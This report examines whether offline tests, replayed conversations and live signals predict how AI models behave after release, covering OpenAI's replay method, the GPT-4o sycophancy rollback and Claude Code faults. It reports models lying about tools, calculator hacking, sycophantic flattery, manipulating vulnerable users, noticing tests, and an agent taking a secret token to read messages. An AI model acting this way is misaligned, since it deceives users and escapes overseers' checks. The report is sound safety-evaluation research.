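To measure the size of the errors, the shop can average the gaps between score and result, ignoring whether the score was too high or too low. Test A is off by 9.2 points on average and test B by 2. Test B looks more accurate, but a shop that relied on it would have kept release 3 and passed up release 5, which is better. A shop that took test A's scores literally would have expected a gain of 35 points between releases 1 and 5 but got 7.

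Test A is more useful because the shop can correct its sizes. In this example,

result in use = 58 + 0.2 × score on test A

so five extra points on the test are worth one point in use, and a release that scored 98% should close 77.6% of cases correctly. Real results would scatter around the line, and the shop would have to check the formula by making forecasts for releases it hadn't used to fit it. It would also need a new formula if the employees or the kind of request changed. No such formula can repair test B, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number leaves the order as it was.

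Luck is one of several things that can make a test look better or worse than it is. A test that scored releases at random would still put three releases in the right order one time in six, and five releases one time in 120.

Changes over time are a bigger problem. Results in use may improve because employees gain experience, while offline scores may rise because test answers leak into the models' training data. The two would then rise together even if the test measured nothing useful. The shop can avoid this by running two or more releases during the same weeks and randomly assigning each case to one of them. It could also compare models from different suppliers that were released around the same time.

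The results in use are uncertain too. Releases 3 and 4 differ by one point, and by the formula for A/B tests, the shop would need about 30,000 cases per release to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 7,700 cases a week, the comparison would take about eight weeks. For most purposes the shop should treat such releases as tied and not fault an offline test for ranking them in the wrong order.

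Finally, the shop normally releases only versions with good offline scores, so it never learns how the others would have done. Similarly, entrance exam scores may predict grades poorly among the students a university admits, partly because all of those students scored high. The shop could include one or two low-scoring versions in a workflow trial, provided they have no known dangerous faults and employees check every draft.

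### Data that would settle the question

One organisation's releases can validate one offline test for one job. To settle whether offline scores predict results in use more generally, researchers would need results from many products, with at least two models of about the same age compared on each. They would finalise the offline scores and publish a forecast before anyone saw the results. They would then run a workflow trial or a randomised live comparison for each product, measuring an outcome chosen by someone other than the models' suppliers or the test's designers. Including a group working without AI would show whether the better model helped at all.

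Forecasts based on offline scores should beat simple rules. When the forecast is which of two models will do better, the obvious rule is to pick the newer one, and a benchmark that only separates old models from new ones adds nothing to that rule. If the two models are the same age, the rule doesn't apply, and the forecast should be compared with a coin toss instead. In a study of 20 products with two rival models on each, a coin toss would pick the better model ten times on average, and would pick it 15 or more times in only about 2% of such studies. When the forecast is how much performance will change, it should be more accurate than assuming that the next release will do exactly as well as the last one.

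Companies already collect much of the data needed to study whether offline scores predict results in use. For such a study, they would have to publish both the offline score and the result in use for every release, including those where the score predicted the result wrongly. Researchers could use the same records to test whether replayed conversations predict results better than test cases written by engineers.

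## Whether replayed conversations can stand in for live use

A replay test starts from real past conversations, so engineers don't have to guess what users will ask. If a new model's replies in those conversations resembled its behavior after release, a company could learn much of what it would learn from live use without exposing anyone to an untested system.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a replay method called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method and compares its forecasts with how OpenAI's own models behaved after release.

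### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has seven steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
3. The new model writes a reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
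5. The researchers add anything it finds to their list, then freeze the AI grader's instructions for every behaviour on the list.
6. The grader labels the new replies, and the share showing each behaviour becomes the forecast.
7. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the model's live replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Freezing the grader stops anyone from redefining a behaviour once the results are in, but it doesn't make the grader accurate. If the grader misses half of all harassment, the forecast and the live rate will both be too low and may still agree. The company therefore needs to apply the usual correction for grader errors before it treats either as the true rate.

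The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4 without having seen the outcomes, but their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. Eleven of the 20 behaviours were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

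### Large changes and small ones

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. They compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In each case, a method scored a point if it correctly predicted whether that kind of content would become more or less common.

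| Actual change in the live rate | Replay | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Replay did much better than the difficult prompts on large changes, partly because of extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change three times and was marked wrong each time. Without extremism, replay got 9 of 10 large changes right and the difficult prompts got 7. Replay's one miss was an important one, on disallowed sexual content, which was then the most common of the nine or close to it. Replay predicted that it would fall by a third with GPT-5.2, but it rose by two-thirds.

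A company deciding on a release doesn't yet know which behaviours will change a lot, so it needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. The published rates allow a rough answer. Replayed conversations predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those 12, and the actual change was also at least 1.5-fold in seven. That is accurate enough to help a safety team choose which behaviours to investigate.

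Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that separates the common ones from the rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

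### Losing to "nothing will change"

Reusing the old rates was the harder baseline to beat, and replay didn't beat it overall. Williams and colleagues scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by how improbable the actual count was under that forecast. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. By a simpler measure, the ratio of forecast to actual rate, replay was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold and on only 3 of the other 9.

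A few behaviours show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay's forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and a company that assumed no change would have missed a threefold rise. In the overall score, replay's error on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out that gain. Calculator hacking accounts for most of replay's remaining shortfall.

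In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The answer may be correct, but the model misleads the user about where it came from. This is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns credit in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their audit on replayed conversations for that model. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before release. It was also the only new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the audit's record is limited to one fairly common fault.

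Replay predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but it tripled. In the roughly 700,000 conversations that the researchers checked after release, the predicted rate implied about 12 cases and the actual rate implied about 250. A safety team that believed the forecast would have stopped worrying about the behaviour as it became more common.

### A forecast revised after release

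The GPT-5.4 forecasts in these results were made after the model's release. Williams and colleagues had registered a first set on 6 March 2026, but after the release they made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day. The team later found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts for difficult prompts, and the other, a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate, had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

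| Forecasts | Replay against no change | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| After the software update | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Here p is the chance of an advantage at least this large if replay were no better than its rival, so small values favour replay. The researchers finished the analysis in the last row after seeing the outcomes, and they say it shouldn't count as confirmation. The only forecasts that could have informed the release decision did not clearly beat either rival. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts simply as pre-registered.

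The same difficulty came up with the next models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, explains that the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software so much. Each improvement may well make replay more accurate, but the improved version has no track record yet.

### Wrong environment or wrong conversations

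Replay can go wrong because the test setting differs from the live product, or because people send the new model different messages from the ones they sent the old model. Once GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by replaying those as well:

forecast / actual = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / actual)

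GPT-5.4 writes the replies in both replays, so the first ratio measures the error from using old conversations and the second measures the error from the environment.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this.

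That is encouraging, because engineers can improve the environment but can't control how users' questions change over time. OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's past conversations with the same model and compared the results with its live behaviour. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error caused by the environment, not how well replay forecasts a new model's behaviour.

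Old conversations caused smaller errors here, but all these models were fairly similar and people used them in similar ways. Rates of misbehaviour changed from week to week even with one model, and for the typical behaviour they varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time, which may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. A shop preparing for January returns would do better to replay messages from late December than a sample from the whole year.

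### Agents and pretend tools

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and those files have changed by the time of the replay. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI uses another AI model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent requests a file or runs a command, the simulator makes up a plausible response. It can draw on the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had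 none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the runs apart.

The result depends on how discerning the judge is. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have missed some of the same things. The original record is also less useful when the new model takes different steps to complete the task, which is when a company most needs to know what will happen.

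OpenAI has since used the method for two releases. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of internal use found increases similar in size to those forecast. The forecast succeeded, but it was easier to make than it sounds because some of the replayed tasks came from people already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

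OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages. Comparing two replays is more reliable than comparing a replay with live use, because both models use the same artificial tools and many of the errors cancel. This makes the 53% reduction more believable than the rate of 34 in 54,218.

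### Whether models notice the replay

A replayed conversation looks real because everything before the last reply comes from a real conversation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested, or evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in live use, in replay and in six groups of conventional tests.

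| Measure | Live use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76.0% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot, often from their format alone, such as exam-style questions. Some of the live conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users who were informally testing it or wanted help with homework.

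For ordinary chat, this is strong evidence that replay removes most of the clues that the model is being tested. The evidence for agents is weaker. When coding tasks were replayed, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because several models did the original work. It prefers the head-to-head test, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. It also found that Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring almost equally often in replay and in live use.

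When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so some awareness may have gone undetected. Replay relies on that reasoning both to detect awareness and to grade several kinds of deception, so it could become less reliable even as the simulated tools improve.

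### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public dataset of anonymised conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected from people who explicitly agreed to their release in return for free access to ChatGPT models.

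The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with private live data. On GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. That accuracy is useful to a regulator with no other data but too low to decide between closely matched models. Replaying WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its live rate, even though people wrote those messages before anyone had seen the behaviour.

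Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but errors on one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

Estimates from WildChat were far less accurate for behaviour typical of agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors on six such behaviours were about 37 times larger than on the rest. The exact figure is doubtful, because those six are among the eight misaligned behaviours whose average error was only 3.6-fold. Larger errors on these behaviours are still plausible, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and hardly any resemble an agent's work.

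Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share private data. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from four companies on WildChat, and their ranking agreed with the one from Petri, Anthropic's test with invented scenarios, in 53 of 55 pairs of models. But both tests may be measuring general quality, and nobody checked the other companies' models against their live use.

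### Shadow running and a silent trial in medicine

Shadow running uses today's conversations instead of old ones. For two weeks, the shop could have a new version of its assistant draft a reply to every incoming request. Employees would see only the current version's draft, and the software would store the new version's draft. The new version would work with current customers and orders and the real software, which removes much of the environment error. It must not be able to send refunds, so the shop would still have to simulate that step.

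Shadow running takes longer than replay. Replay can get through a year of conversations as fast as the computers can process them, and engineers can repeat it after every edit. Shadow running gives the shop about 7,700 cases a week, and if engineers find a fault in the setup, they lose the weeks they have already run it.

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on new patients as they arrive but does not show clinicians its predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts from infants' ultrasound images whether a swollen kidney is obstructed. The model had scored 0.90 during development but scored 0.50 in the silent trial, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of obstructed from unobstructed cases scores 1.

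The team traced the failure to differences in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of silent-trial patients. A test on stored data had not revealed a complete failure. Because the trial was silent, no child's treatment depended on the faulty predictions. The trial couldn't show whether clinicians would make better decisions with the model, because none of them used it.

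### Replies that nobody answers

In both replay and shadow running, the customer never sees the new version's reply. Suppose the shop's new version asks a customer for a photograph where the old one approved the refund. The customer might send it, give up or get angry. The stored conversation can't show which, because the customer's next message responds to the old version's reply.

OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in its early experiments, so it replays only one. That may be enough to find faults that appear in a single reply, but it is less convincing for harm that builds up over a conversation. Replay forecast emotional reliance at a third of its live rate, possibly because the new model had written only the last reply and not the earlier ones that might have encouraged the attachment. The environment could also explain the gap. A simulated user could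 continue the conversation, but in the Oxford study simulated patients failed to predict how real people used medical chatbots.

Replayed conversations also miss new kinds of use. People stop asking a model for things it does badly, so its old conversations contain few of the requests they will make once a better model arrives. If the shop's new assistant can read photographs, last year's messages will hardly test that ability. Shadow running has the same problem, because customers don't know that the new version exists.

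Neither method can show harm outside the conversation, because a draft that nobody received can't cause any. Shadow running lets the shop compare each hidden draft with the refund an employee approved, but the employee saw the old version's draft first and may have been swayed by it. The comparison will therefore tend to favour new versions that agree with the old one, even where the old one was wrong.

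Some harms are also too rare for a replay of this size to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial testing and targeted tests for rarer behaviour.

### Whose conversations

Replay doesn't expose users to the risk of an untested reply, but it still uses what they wrote. OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account details and identifying information, and the researchers published only totals. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through OpenAI's API. The coding tasks came from OpenAI employees.

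WildChat's contributors agreed specifically to publication, which is stronger consent than a general permission to improve models. But they knew that strangers might read what they wrote, and they may have asked their most sensitive questions elsewhere. Stricter consent can therefore make the sample less representative. Neither kind of permission covers the other people users write about, such as a sick relative or a difficult manager.

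The exclusions also limit what the forecasts cover. If the shop uses its model through the API, none of its traffic is in OpenAI's sample, and a low forecast rate for ChatGPT is only indirect evidence about how the shop's model handles refunds. For direct evidence, the shop would have to replay its own customers' messages, which those customers may not expect. It could reduce the privacy risk by removing names and order numbers, keeping the messages on its own systems and deleting the copies after each test.

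### An independent test of replay

So far, OpenAI has chosen the conversations, written the software, supplied the grader and reported the results. Outsiders may soon be able to check them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

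A convincing test of replay would cover several releases from at least two companies. Before each release, assessors would seal a copy of the forecasts and the software that produced them. The company could keep improving its software, but only the sealed version would count. Assessors would also seal forecasts based on difficult prompts and on the assumption of no change. They would add shadow running on a small share of traffic to help show how much of any error came from using old conversations.

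People would label random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies, so that the test didn't rest on one AI grader. The assessors could also train several models with hidden faults of known frequency and check how many of those faults the audit missed. After release, they would follow whole conversations and compare how the new model behaved when it had written every reply with how it behaved when it took over from an older model. The difference would measure what single-reply replay leaves out.

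The assessors should also set the pass mark in advance. They might require replay's forecasts to be more accurate, on average across all behaviours, than assuming no change, and never to underestimate the rate of a serious behaviour by more than threefold. A company whose replay passed release after release could reasonably use the forecasts to decide how cautiously to begin live use of a similar chat model. On the GPT-5.4 results, replay would fail both requirements. For now, it is better suited to finding faults and comparing models than to certifying that a fault is rare.

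## Whether live signals reveal harm in time

A company that can't predict every fault before release has to find the rest afterwards. Defenders of learning from live use think this works because large numbers of users run into problems quickly and engineers can restore the previous version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI argues that "real-world use helps us spot problems" in subtle areas such as tone. Critics reply that the usual signals, such as thumbs-up ratings and return visits, measure whether people like a product. They can miss harm or make it look like success, and even a good signal arrives only after the fault has affected someone.

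### The GPT-4o rollback, day by day

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose among many candidates for a spring 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI ran a small A/B test of the few versions with the best offline scores for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

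The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favorable metrics, and it chose to follow the metrics.

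| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release, and users soon complain of absurd flattery |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, it concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night it changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | It begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
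| Friday 2 May | It publishes a detailed account |

Public use revealed the fault within three days, after offline tests and an A/B test had missed it, which is an argument for learning from live use. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of full release reached a huge number of people. The flattery was also unusually blatant. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

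The rollback didn't end the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this in a post about "the last couple of" updates. He had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and it didn't release a less flattering default model until August.

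Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that a company can overlook serious harm while its ratings and usage figures look good, though they don't show how many of the crises the flattery caused, since some might have happened anyway. OpenAI took three days to recognise the obvious flattery in HH, but about five months passed between the first emails and the safer model.

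### How approval can cause a fault and hide it

In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several measures, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these measures. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but invented numbers can show how this happens. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight w, then

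honest reply = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.9 − 0.3w

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Once w passes 0.5, training favours flattery. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings will then show approval rising from 60% to 90%, so the fault will look like an improvement.

Experiments suggest that people approve of replies that mislead them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, they rated its replies 9% higher for quality. These ratings leave out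 the other person in the conflict, who might have received an apology. The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat, so it doesn't show what people later did.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to search over 500,000 rated live interactions with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a suspicion of persecution. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to these interactions, and also when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average for harms that users often recognised, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it. The classifier makes mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, a company that relied on these ratings would have learned mainly about the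 harms users had noticed.

People don't always prefer a more flattering model, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the version told to prioritise accuracy scored 81.9%, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. In two studies with a total of 398 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't clearly prefer either sycophantic version to the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. A company that followed such ratings might reject a more accurate model, but it wouldn't necessarily make its models more and more flattering.

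After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and improve its other offline tests and A/B measures.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Volunteers would sometimes try a model before its general release.
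- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The first promise matters most because it would let testers' doubts stop a version like HH. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant rating, but someone who has adopted a false belief may stay satisfied for months. Commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

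### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic took weeks to explain why its coding agent, Claude Code, had deteriorated in spring 2026, even though faults that make a product worse at its job should be easier to detect than faults that users like. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the deterioration to three changes.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Duration | Effect on users |
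|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays | 4 March – 7 April | 34 days | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Software that should have cleared old reasoning once, after an idle hour, kept clearing it at every later turn | 26 March – 10 April | 15 days | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools, and usage limits probably ran out faster |
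| A new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and usually 100 in its final reply | 16–20 April | 4 days | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic's tests detected a slight loss of intelligence from the first change. The company judged that faster replies were worth it, but users disagreed. The second change passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Its bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the third change. Later, engineers removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

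Customers had meanwhile gathered their own evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, which found that Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing code and needed more correction. The head of Claude Code replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data. In a later article, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), Nolan reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong, and that some users felt "gaslit". Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency. For example, it had announced the change in reasoning effort inside the product, although many users complained that the notice wasn't prominent enough.

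Anthropic says that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also says it will run broad tests on each model whenever it changes the standing instructions, and check the effect of individual lines. It plans to give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial period and release them gradually. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the faults. This supports the case for learning from live use, though the users who helped diagnose the faults were unpaid and had bought the product.

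### The earlier faults of 2025

Anthropic had been through something similar the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the computer systems that run its models:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Engineers deployed a fix 30 days later, on 4 September.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. Engineers removed it on 2 September.
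- Another change in late August triggered a hidden software bug that sometimes discarded the likeliest next word. Engineers reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

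Some faults ended sooner for particular models. Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic reported that one fault had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes of all the reported problems.

In both years, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its tests didn't reproduce what users described. In 2025, the tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its final answers could still pass. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations.

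Anthropic responded in 2025 by promising more sensitive tests and continuous testing on its live systems. Those measures may have helped with server faults, but the 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products. Tests run directly on the models through Anthropic's API would have missed these faults because the API was unaffected.

### Why the signals failed, and some remedies

An average can hide a badly affected minority. In the 2025 routing fault, follow-up messages tended to go back to the same wrong server. Suppose 10,000 people each send 100 messages, and 0.8% of the messages get bad replies. If the 8,000 bad replies are spread at random, most people get one or none. If they all go to the same 80 people, those people get only bad replies. The average is 0.8% in both cases, so engineers should also count bad replies per person and set a limit for the worst-affected users.

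The harmed minority may also be unusually vulnerable. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed this, and overall approval could miss it too. If approval rises from 80% to 84% among the other 98%, the total rises to 82.3% even if every harmed user gives a thumbs-down.

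The practical remedy is to let a harm measure block a release, however good the average looks. The shop could have people check how often the refund assistant wrongly refuses customers who write in poor English, and set the highest acceptable rate before the test. It should keep this measure out of the assistant's training, so that the assistant doesn't learn to satisfy the checkers as HH learned to please users.

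Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. In the earlier example, suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.3 and each of two changes adds 0.15. Either change alone raises the weight to 0.45, and training still favours the honest reply. Together they raise it to 0.6, and training favours the flattering reply. Engineers should therefore test the exact combination they plan to release, then remove one change at a time to see which matters. With five changes, this takes six tests, whereas testing every combination would take 32.

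Complaints about a small fault are hard to notice among ordinary ones. If 2% of the shop's 7,700 weekly cases lead to complaints, it gets about 154 a week, give or take 12. Suppose a server fault affects 0.8% of cases and raises their complaint rate to 30%. That adds about 17 complaints, too few to stand out in one week. But if the log records which server handled each case, engineers will find about 18 complaints among the 62 cases on the faulty server, where they would expect one. Recording which experiments were running would expose other faults in the same way.

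Experts who doubt a release need a set way to raise their concerns with the people who decide on it. Willison (2025) considered it OpenAI's biggest mistake to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, because testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. A company could ask a worried tester to describe the behaviour and give examples, then delay the release for a few days while someone builds a test for it. A manager who isn't responsible for the launch date would make the decision and record the reasons. After a year or two, the company could compare the testers' doubts with what happened to see how far to trust them.

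### How soon is soon enough

The number of people harmed before a fix depends on how many reports the company needs before it acts, and on how long it then takes:

people harmed ≈ reports needed / share of harmed people who report + people harmed per day × days from alarm to fix

Suppose a faulty update to the shop's assistant harms 22 customers a day, one in ten of them complains, and the shop investigates after five complaints. About 50 customers will be harmed before the investigation starts. If the fix takes ten more days, the total reaches about 270. A one-day fix would reduce it to about 72, and if half of the harmed customers also complained, it would fall to about 32. If nobody reports the harm, complaints will never trigger an investigation, so the shop needs another way to detect the fault.

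To show that monitoring works, a company would need to publish when each serious fault began, when the first sign appeared, when staff recognised it and when the last user was safe. Counting from the first complaint would leave out the period when nobody had noticed the fault. The company should also report how many people encountered the fault, how many it harmed and how badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have published useful dates, and Anthropic has published some exposure figures, but their accounts don't include the number of people harmed.

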